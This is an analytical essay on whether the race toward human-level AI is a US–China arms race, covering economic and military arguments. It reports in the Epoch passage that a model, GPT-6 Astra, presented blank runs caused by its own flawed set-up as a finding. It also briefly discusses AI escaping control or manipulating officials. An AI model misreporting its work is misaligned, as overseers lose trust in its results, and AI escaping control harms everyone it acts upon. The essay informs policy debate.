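# Is the race to build human-level AI a national arms race, and what roadmaps do governments have for it?

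## What would make this an arms race, and what is being raced for

Human-level AI is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can. Policy papers usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A few companies say they are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek in China. Politicians and company leaders, most of them American, describe this work as a race between nations in which only the United States and China matter, and many of them call it an arms race.

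The phrase "arms race" makes two claims. The first is that states are competing for military power and spurring each other on. The second is that the competition has an end point, and that whoever reaches it first will gain something the runner-up will not. Strong evidence for one claim can leave the other unsupported.

### Arms races and finish lines

An arms race is a competition in which states build up military power in response to one another. Two countries that both buy more tanks because their economies are growing, or because each is worried about a third country, are not in an arms race with each other.

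Scholars of international relations often explain arms races by the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds in kind, which prompts the first state to arm itself further. This can continue even if neither government wants a war, because neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for.

Britain and Germany went through such a cycle before the First World War. In 1898 the German parliament funded a large battle fleet, and two years later it roughly doubled the plan. The British relied on imported food and kept only a small army, so they saw the fleet as a threat to their survival. In 1906 they launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and guns made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own large stock of them. Germany began building dreadnoughts too, and in 1908 it stepped up the pace to four big ships a year. The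 British Admiralty then feared that German yards were secretly working far ahead of their published programme. The fear was exaggerated, but it led the government to order eight new ships in a single year. Britain kept its lead at sea, but the two countries still went to war in 1914. Historians disagree about how much the naval race contributed to the war.

In that contest, each navy's strength mattered only relative to the other's, and both sides could keep building as long as they had the money, so no ship could have ended it. Mistaken beliefs, as well as true ones, drove the spending. This happened again in the Cold War, when Americans armed to close a "missile gap" that did not exist.

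A race to a finish line works differently from an arms race. It has a definite end and need not involve weapons. Who is ahead halfway hardly matters, and second place may be worth very little. The contest to put people on the Moon was a race of this kind. After American astronauts landed in July 1969, the Soviet landing programme lost most of its point.

People who speak of an arms race to human-level AI combine these two kinds of contest, relying on a theory about what happens after such AI arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the theory. AI systems that can do AI research help to build better systems, which help to build better ones again, and the gains may spread to the design and manufacture of the chips on which the systems run. Researchers call this hypothesised rapid rise an intelligence explosion. A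 country that entered it a few months ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. In this theory, human-level AI matters mostly because it is the point where the feedback takes hold.

The theory may be wrong. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and daily practice before they change anything. But Rendall and colleagues also think the mere possibility of such a prize could set off a security dilemma. The Admiralty's mistake shows that governments can race for a prize that does not exist.

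### What would count as arriving

The more distant goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Since 29 September 2026, "Super Intelligence" has also been the US executive branch's official name for all AI, including ordinary software, so a federal document that uses the phrase may not be about superhuman AI.

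Human-level AI is harder to define. Rendall and colleagues define it as a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and they treat it as not yet achieved. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts whose estimates implied a 50 per cent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that the predicted dates have since moved considerably earlier, and that a few people think human-level AI already exists.

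Four of those people are a philosopher, two specialists in machine learning and language, and a scholar of data science and policy at the University of California San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argued that the evidence is clear and the answer is yes. Their method, as Erika Johnson describes it in an article for the university, is to judge machines as we judge each other. They look for breadth, meaning ability across mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

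- At the level of the Turing test, a machine shows basic literacy and holds an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues argue that the best language models had passed the first two tiers by the time of their paper. They do not require the third, since hardly any human would pass it. They also answer the usual objections by comparing models with people. Confidently stating falsehoods does not rule out intelligence, they argue, because people have false memories. Neither does lacking a body, because nobody thought Stephen Hawking less intelligent for dealing with other physicists almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

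The argument depends mostly on the comparison with one individual. Nobody expects a single person to do every job, so a system can meet this standard despite very large gaps in its abilities. A critical reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that the four authors slip from talking about general intelligence to talking about AGI. The slip may be harmless in philosophy, but it matters in politics because a minister who hears that AGI has arrived will picture a machine that can take over the work of a laboratory or a general staff. A system could be intelligent in the way a clever person is without being able to do that.

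Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test much closer to the minister's picture. Its staff gave leading models some of their regular work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they use for human employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. They warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, since the marks the models earned may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the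 models could do.

A month later, newer versions were out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two and four other models on real Epoch tasks, and none of the six met the employee standard.

I would not lean too hard on that zero, if only because of how Epoch arrived at its list of tasks.

Hong and colleagues had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If tasks are dropped once models learn to do them, a test will keep showing failures for a long time. Epoch is also a small organisation with its own tastes, and many able people would fail its tasks in their first week. Still, anyone would count mistaking a fault in the set-up for a discovery as a failure.

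Others put the bar in between. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November 2026 post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick sets it at an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He admits that this leaves out most jobs, in which the computer is only one part of the work. He says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this bar, since it is brilliant in many areas but well behind people in others, which are getting harder to describe. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already said that AGI is here when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

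If Chen and colleagues are right, several companies had crossed the line by early 2026, but no state gained command over the others as a result, and the contest continued. In that case, either the line that matters lies further along, somewhere near the intelligence explosion, or there is no single line and the contest is more like the naval one.

A more suspicious reading is that the vagueness is useful. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that a promise with no clear definition and no fixed date is nearly impossible to check, and so can hold the attention of investors and governments for years. Insulin, by contrast, had a narrow purpose, and a failure would have been obvious. Without a clear definition, a government can spend a great deal on pursuing AGI even though its own officials would not recognise it if they reached it. The paper's doubts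 about AGI's technical feasibility have held up less well than its point about definitions.

### How the race claim spread

Politicians spoke of an AI race well before they spoke of AGI. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Two years later a US commission on AI and national security called the technology critical to American military superiority. They all meant AI in general, including drones, surveillance and factory automation, and nobody described a point at which the race would be won.

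The idea that the race has a finish line took hold after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and AI companies did much to promote it. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) writes that the leading laboratories' early announcements emphasized benefits for all humanity and risks to safety. Over the two years before she wrote, the laboratories and their investors increasingly described a zero-sum contest for global power. She thinks this language wins government support at home but also gives China a reason to join a race it might otherwise have stayed out of. The claim that there is such a contest may be true, but companies that want cheap electricity and light regulation benefit from making it, which is a reason to seek evidence from other sources.

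By 2024 the idea had reached Washington. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a widely read essay urging the United States to reach superintelligence before China. In November a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in 2025, and by September 2026 the president was declaring that whoever wins AI wins.

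Rendall and colleagues, who quote that line, describe the race as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States. They judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, a largely American account of what the two countries were doing spread between 2022 and 2026. That account can still become true, since Chinese officials read American plans and have to decide how seriously to take them.

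### An early objection: going fast may not help the one who does it

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, objected to the arms-race comparison when it was just becoming common. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) argued that one side can in theory pull ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but that with advanced AI the winner may be the AI itself, if it becomes more capable than people and pursues goals that conflict with theirs.

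In Time in May 2023, Grace compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully. One person reasons that a sprint might break the ice and drown them all, but that he would at least sprint more carefully than Bob, who might be about to go. Grace concluded that on AI we could be in "the exact opposite of a race", where each person does best by moving slowly.

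This argument is about self-interest. Speeding up makes sense only if the expected gain (the added chance of winning times the value of winning) exceeds the expected loss (the added chance of disaster times everything the sprinter would lose). In a familiar arms race, the expected loss is small enough that each side does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built. Grace argues that with AI the expected loss might exceed the gain, which would make sprinting a mistake even for someone who cares about nobody else, and possibly even when Bob is already running.

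Three years later, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) concedes that the point is hard to get across, because the companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast. She compares it to telling people that a group of champions aggressively playing chess are not in a tournament. She disputes that going fast is good for those who do it.

Even if Grace is right that states are wrong about what they stand to gain, they could still be in an arms race by the definition above, each building in response to the other. The strength of her objection depends on how much danger speed adds, and experts differ widely on that. Someone who thinks speed adds almost no danger will see an ordinary race, and will think Grace is advising one side to lose it.

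### Five races, or one

Another objection is that talk of a single race focuses on the wrong contest. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, count at least five races between the United States and China. They call the first the race to innovate. It is a race to AGI, which they describe as a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. This is a much higher standard than Chen and colleagues set, and is close to superintelligence. Kahl and Mitre say American companies have a narrow lead in this race, with the best Chinese models only months behind.

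The second race is to use AI in armed forces and intelligence agencies. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage here, because its government requires civilian industry and the military to share technology, while American agencies buy slowly and resist changing how they operate. The third is to spread AI through the whole economy. American firms are strong in software, but China leads the world in installing industrial robots and has begun to run "dark factories" that work around the clock without people. The fourth is to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and technical standards. David Sacks, while serving as the White House's AI adviser, said the United States wins this race if 80 per cent of the world uses American technology and loses if 80 per cent uses Chinese technology. Kahl and Mitre worry that American investment goes to rich partner countries while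 China offers poorer ones subsidised systems that are good enough.

The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts corners on safety to keep up. Nobody is trying to win it, so it is better described as a hazard of the other four races. Kahl and Mitre want both governments to avoid it, and suggest they start by exchanging information about AI incidents.

Kahl and Mitre mainly argue that the first race may settle less than people think. If rivals have similar models within months, the advantage goes to whoever uses them better. This seriously challenges the idea of a finish line, but it depends on the gap staying small, and people who believe in an intelligence explosion would say the gap will grow. Kahl and Mitre are also advising the United States on how to win, so they describe several races without asking whether "race" is the right word for each. Only the second is directly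 about military power. The third and fourth look like ordinary commercial rivalry between two large economies, which may last for decades and can benefit both.

### Nine questions

"Arms race" is therefore too loose a label to accept or reject whole. Four questions take it apart:

- **Are the competitors states?** Companies train the leading models. A rivalry between companies becomes a contest between states only so far as governments direct it, pay for it or take it over.
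- **Is the object military power?** A model that writes software can also find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so the answer may be "partly". What counts is what governments want the technology for, and what they do with it.
- **Does each side react to the other?** Rising budgets in both countries are weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be a decision in one capital that officials took because of a decision in the other.
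- **Is there a prize for being first?** The Anglo-German naval race had none, so an arms race can do without one. But most of the case for hurrying towards human-level AI depends on it.

The governments' plans need a separate test, because a country can race without a plan and can publish a plan without racing. A roadmap, in the sense that matters here, is a government plan that says how the country will get to human-level AI and what it will do then. The Apollo programme shows what a serious one looks like. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade was out. Congress paid, and NASA was answerable for the result. Five questions follow:

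- **Is there a defined target?** A plan that mentions AGI without defining it allows anyone to announce success, or to deny it.
- **Are there dated steps?** A single distant year, with nothing to check before it, does not amount to a schedule.
- **Is there money?** The sum should be for this purpose, and separate from general spending on research or data centres.
- **Is there a responsible body?** Some office has to answer for it if the work fails.
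- **Is there a rule for arrival or danger?** Apollo's planners did not have to ask who would control the Moon once they reached it, or what to do if it began to act against them. A plan for human-level AI should name who decides, and what happens next, on the day a developer reports that it has succeeded or that it has lost control of a model.

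## The economic gains expected from being first

Governments cite economic growth as one reason to be first. In January the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) contrasted the last 25 years, in which many poorer countries grew faster than the richest ones, with a coming AI transformation of the American economy. In April the AI chapter of the president's yearly economic report, the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that AI able to do every human task would bring "absolutely explosive growth", but analysed only specialised AI. The official analysis therefore leaves out the one case that would justify a race to human-level AI, and the argument for such a race comes from elsewhere.

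The argument extends the idea of an intelligence explosion to the whole economy. It holds that AI would speed up all kinds of research and so raise growth, and that the leader's gains would compound before anyone else caught up. Anyone with the technology would get the faster research and growth, so being first matters only for the compounding.

### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the boldest detailed case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. To convey the pace, they replay the twentieth century at ten times its speed, so that the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project starts and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

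The world's supply of human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI's grows far faster. By 2025 estimates, the computing power used to train leading models was rising 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it three times as effective each year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the hardware available to run models was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these last two trends would allow 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the world's research. Once AI does as much as all human researchers combined, total research effort begins to grow at AI's rate.

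To work out how much extra effort a century in a decade would take, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects researchers duplicating each other's work, so ten times the effort yields only about 5.6 times the progress. The exponent −2.4 reflects ideas getting harder to find, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort yields about a fifth as much progress.

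Making progress ten times faster then takes an immediate 21.5-fold jump in research effort. To keep up that pace as new ideas get harder to find, effort must also grow by 40 per cent a year, a further 29-fold increase over the decade. In total, effort rises about 620-fold, which averages roughly one doubling a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. In their cautious scenario, AI matches human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still rises ten-million-fold over the following decade, which by their formula would bring more than three hundred years of progress. This estimate is so far above the requirement that the conclusion would hold even if their trends were wrong by a factor of a thousand, though an error in the formula would be more serious.

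### Where the chain could break

MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss one such error in a footnote, and credit the point to the economist Phil Trammell. Suppose a growing number of AI researchers first take on the work that many can do at once. Eventually, newcomers can do little but wait for experiments that have to happen one after another. With a formula that reflects this, a ten million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth to 19.6 per cent a year. That still exceeds the 15 per cent or so needed for a tenfold speed-up, but only before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on this version "the case no longer seems clear".

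The disagreement is over how much of research is thinking rather than waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and anything that can be simulated would advance very quickly, and that all the extra thinking would let scientists design every experiment extremely well. They also raise the required effort another tenfold to account for laboratories and equipment. But the formula behind that adjustment assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, whereas a drug trial that must follow patients for five years takes five years however well it is designed.

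Faster technical progress does not turn directly into faster economic growth. When one sector becomes very productive, its prices fall and its share of the economy may shrink. This happened to farming, which now produces less than 1 per cent of US output. Even a century's progress in mathematics and software might therefore raise national income by much less than a century's worth of growth.

An intelligence explosion that relied on better software alone would sustain itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the software's performance, and this held through many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of this at roughly even. Most inventions that help researchers fall well short of this threshold. The Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier, presumably helped Xerox's engineers develop the next one, but it did not set off runaway improvement in photocopiers.

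AI researchers were more doubtful about the timing in the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. AI has advanced a great deal since, so the answers may be out of date. The timing still matters, because every large economy would have time to join in if the progress took thirty years rather than two.

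Growth on the scale that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine would also need factories and power stations, which they expect robots to build without human labour. In their example, an automated factory takes two years to build another, and three-quarters of all such factories are building new ones at any time, so the stock grows by about 32 per cent a year. They leave out permit delays because, they argue, a country that waived permits would soon have most of the world's industry.

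This answer to the problem of regulation implies that, if building is the bottleneck, the country that builds fastest wins, even if another country trained the model first. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that authoritarian states might gain the advantage, because they can save more of their income and ignore environmental rules.

Economists have not settled how large the economic gains from AI would be. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models that range from explosive growth to growth held back by bottlenecks, and calls the results "radically assumption-sensitive". *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a future of AI assistants with one of AI that works on its own, and finds a large but not explosive difference. It estimates that forgoing autonomous AI through 2045 would cost the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output,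 depending on attitudes to risk.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose all the links hold, and country A gets the technology L years before country B. During those years, A's economy grows at an annual rate of *a* and B's at *b*. If the two economies start at the same size, A's will be ((1+*a*)/(1+*b*))^L times the size of B's when B gets the technology.

| Yearly growth, A against B | Half-year lead | Two-year lead | Ten-year lead |
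|---|---|---|---|
| 4% against 2% | 1.01 times | 1.04 times | 1.21 times |
| 30% against 3% | 1.12 times | 1.59 times | 10 times |
| 100% against 3% | 1.39 times | 3.8 times | 760 times |

With a half-year lead, A gains 1 per cent from an ordinary boom, 12 per cent if its economy grows by 30 per cent a year, and 39 per cent if its economy doubles every year. A government would welcome a 39 per cent gain, but that would not let A dictate terms to the world. These figures are also on the high side, because they assume that growth jumps on the first day. A very large gain would require explosive growth, a lead of many years, or some of both.

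The sum leaves out what happens after B gets the technology. If both countries then grow at the same steady rate, A stays ahead by the same proportion. But growth might keep accelerating, and Davidson (2025) argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that the leading country could then pull ever further ahead without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. For example, if B always follows A's path six months behind, A is 1.4 times B's size while output doubles every year, but would be 64 times B's size if output came to double every month.

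Such acceleration could not last forever. Once A ran short of energy or materials and slowed down, B would catch up, unless A had used its size to claim the resources B needed.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models when an early lead in AI fades and when it compounds. He gives one economy a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, then tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in AI quality, AI use and hardware. The lead can compound because better AI encourages wider use, developers learn from that use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and the gradual spread of technology help the follower catch up.

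The follower caught up in about a fifth of 4,000 runs with very different assumptions. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the gap widened slowly, and the leader ended about 30 per cent ahead on average.

Those proportions depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The model represents an intelligence explosion by a number that is positive when a technological lead widens itself. Sytsma drew that number evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight runs assumed an explosion from the start. Roughly three-quarters of those runs ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others, so an explosion was present in 96 per cent of the hundredfold cases. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it.

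Sytsma's analysis is more useful as a guide to what a follower could do. It tested a strong effort to deny the leader chips and infrastructure, starting once the leader was five times richer than the follower. This prevented 93 per cent of the cases in which the gap would have grown to a hundredfold if there was no explosion, but 12 per cent if there was one. A follower who believed an explosion was coming would therefore have reason to act early.

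### How long a lead lasts

So far, leads have been short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. An important reason was that developers learned to get more from each unit of computing, which makes it cheaper to follow than to lead. The South China Morning Post (2026), which Alibaba owns, reports that in June 2026 a manager at Alibaba's cloud business put China's best models "100 days behind". Even if A's economy doubled every year, a 100-day lead would gain it only about 20 per cent.

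A rival may be able to catch up by stealing or copying the leader's technology. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that current security cannot stop a determined state from stealing a model, and that a country afraid of being left behind might sabotage the leader. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to "reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first". This advice makes sense only if a rival can copy the leader's technology, in which case an American lead is no safer than a Chinese one.

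A country that copies a rival's model still needs data centres to run it, however. If AI systems are workers, the country with more chips has more workers, even when both countries use the same model. In Sytsma's runs without an explosion, nearly all the hundredfold gaps came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. For a lasting advantage, having the chips and electricity to use human-level AI might therefore matter more than reaching it a few months early.

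### Inventing a technology and adopting it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that inventors gain the most from a technology, even when they keep their lead. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they eventually change most industries. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that historians have paid too much attention to who led in the glamorous new sectors. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine-based production through its factories. In a 2025 interview with GZERO Media, *Winning the AI race isn't about who invented it first*, Ding said that national power comes from using a technology on a large scale.

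This spread, or diffusion, is slow because firms have to reorganise and workers have to learn. A country needs many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant laboratories. Lee (2026), in *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact*, applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that countries other than the United States and China could gain a great deal by adopting it well. *AI's Economic Winners*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that the gains will also depend on a country's labour market, its public finances and whether people who lose their jobs can still afford to buy things.

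It is harder to say whether this favours the United States or China. China's government has made adoption a priority, but Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, found that the country had been slow to take up earlier digital technologies and was likely to struggle with AI too. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that surveys contradict each other, depending on whom they ask and what they count as adoption.

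Believers in an intelligence explosion can reasonably reply to Ding that a human-level AI, unlike electricity, might itself do much of the reorganising that has slowed earlier technologies, such as redesigning factories, and would not need years of training. It would still need permission to run a hospital or a power grid, and the people in charge may be slow to grant it. Ding's history is a good guide to AI as a tool, but a weaker one to AI that can replace the engineers who install it.

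### What the figures show so far

American economic output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, or 1.1 per cent over the quarter, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4 per cent. New figures for software prices accounted for most of the revision to investment.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure of whether AI is helping people get more done. In the US, it rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The government has since raised its estimate of output, so the quarterly productivity figure may also be revised up.

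An extra 0.7 percentage points a year is valuable, but much of that period came before AI was in wide use. It is also hard to tell how much of the recent growth comes from using AI and how much from building it. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026), an Associated Press report on the first estimate, gave annual growth rates of 37.4 per cent for investment in information-processing equipment and 9.6 per cent for software. Building a data centre adds to output even if no one does anything useful with it later. Productivity figures are similarly hard to interpret. RAND notes that output per hour can rise because workers are more skilled, because they have more equipment, or because the economy gets more from the same workers and equipment. Only the last would suggest that AI is changing how well the economy works.

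None of this refutes MacAskill and Moorhouse, because the explosion they describe begins only when AI does as much research as people do. RAND also points out that earlier transformative technologies took time to show their full effects. For now, though, the United States is in the top row of the table, where a half-year lead is worth about as much as one quarter of strong economic growth.

### Turning a capability into power

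CNAS argues that a country that built human-level AI first and kept its lead would not automatically become dominant. It would have to apply the technology to particular valuable tasks, and do so more cheaply than by other means. CNAS warns that this could sometimes prove unworkable. For example, a system that matched the best engineers but cost more to run than employing them would be a scientific triumph but add little to national income.

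CNAS identifies five mechanisms through which human-level AI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend or escape their control
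- the political effects that follow from all this, at home and abroad

CNAS calls its analysis "informed speculation", and the list does not indicate how much each mechanism would matter. But it does show that arriving first could weaken a country. Loss of control might do the most damage to whoever runs the most powerful system. Rapid growth could also put people out of work faster than a government could help them, and CNAS recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society.

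The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a massive economic lead would not make it safe to invade a rival with nuclear weapons.

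## The military advantage expected from being first

Fearon is answering the much bigger claim that the first country to build superintelligence could disarm its rivals, even of their nuclear weapons. If that were true, a country that fell a few months behind could lose its independence, and its leaders might accept almost any risk to avoid that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the standard account of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough for complete world domination. Katja Grace summarizes his reasoning for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). In some of the historical contests Bostrom considered, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. As with economic growth, the same gap matters far more if progress keeps accelerating. A project that begins advancing toward superintelligence just after the leader may therefore still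 be far weaker when the leader reaches it.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a reply that Grace published with her summary, that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate anyone. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By contrast, the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would only have to triple its output to match all other countries combined, if theirs stayed the same. Its government would also have to control the technology. Grace notes that even AI more capable than all of humanity could give nobody a decisive advantage, if many people and organisations controlled the copies.

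People who expect such an advantage often cite the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas, each of which began with a few hundred men. Readers of Grace's summary pointed out that the Spaniards also brought diseases and gained many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could find allies too, by working through human factions already at odds. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), he argued from historical cases that a leader could pull decisively ahead even if AI improved without a sudden jump.

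Leopold Aschenbrenner based an argument for American policy on this idea. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he compares the holder of superintelligence to the coalition that fought Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's was.

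At ten times the normal pace, a country would need a lead of two or three years to open a gap as wide as the one in 1991. The 100-day lead that the Alibaba manager described would be worth less than three years of ordinary progress, which is less time than a new fighter aircraft usually takes to develop. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might still be enough if AI improves explosively, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones.

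Iraq, however, could not destroy an American city. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem but argues that the advantage would probably be decisive even against a nuclear power.

### Five ways around a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons deter an attack because their owner can still hit back after a surprise strike, an ability that strategists call a secure second strike. To remove this ability, an attacker must destroy every weapon before launch or intercept every one in flight.

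*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military success. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) A state with "subnuclear dominance" could beat its rivals in anything short of nuclear war. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise their nuclear weapons, and so could treat its rivals as it liked. Most of the proposed routes lead more easily to subnuclear dominance than to a monopoly.

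An AI with superhuman hacking skills might try to cut a government off from its nuclear forces, but it would have to break into systems that nuclear powers already keep largely separate from outside networks. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links were restored. The defender can also isolate its systems more strictly and back up its encryption with random codes on paper. Fearon offers no defense against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, but he suspects that a country facing such an AI would have more urgent problems than its nuclear forces.

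Conventional forces are easier targets. Fearon thinks that an AI able to clear intruders out of its side's networks while crippling the enemy's could greatly help an invasion, at least for a while. If both sides had good hackers, this might be mildly calming, since neither could be confident that its complicated plans would work.

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. AI might combine data from many sensors to locate them, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. The attacker would still have to build and place the sensors, then destroy all the targets at nearly the same moment. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attempts to destroy them are independent. If each attempt has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per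 cent. At 95 per cent it is below 1 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 90 per cent, which still leaves about a one in ten chance of a nuclear reply. The attacker would not know which figure was right, because nobody can rehearse such an attack.

The defender can also make the search harder by adding decoys and moving at random. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that the calculations needed to find every target at once may be beyond any possible computer. If missile submarines did become easy to find in the oceans, the nuclear powers could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy hunters could not follow.

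Missile defence has to deal with whatever survives. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reported intercepting 99 per cent of some 300 missiles and drones. Against 300 nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let three through. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for every missile, but the factories and interceptors would take time to build, and rivals would probably notice. They could respond with more missiles, decoys, and missiles that change course unpredictably. They could also stop relying on missiles. Fearon thinks American missile defence, and the American withdrawal from a treaty limiting it, helped prompt Russia to develop Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that did not require advanced AI.

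Faster weapons research would itself produce better sensors and cheaper interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues regard superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation, which makes its value hard to put a limit on. But Fearon stresses that turning designs into working forces takes many small decisions by people who often want different things. He suspects that the country that uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient will gain the most militarily, which may depend more on its politics than on its AI. A new weapon of mass destruction might change little between nuclear powers, because each can already destroy the other's cities.

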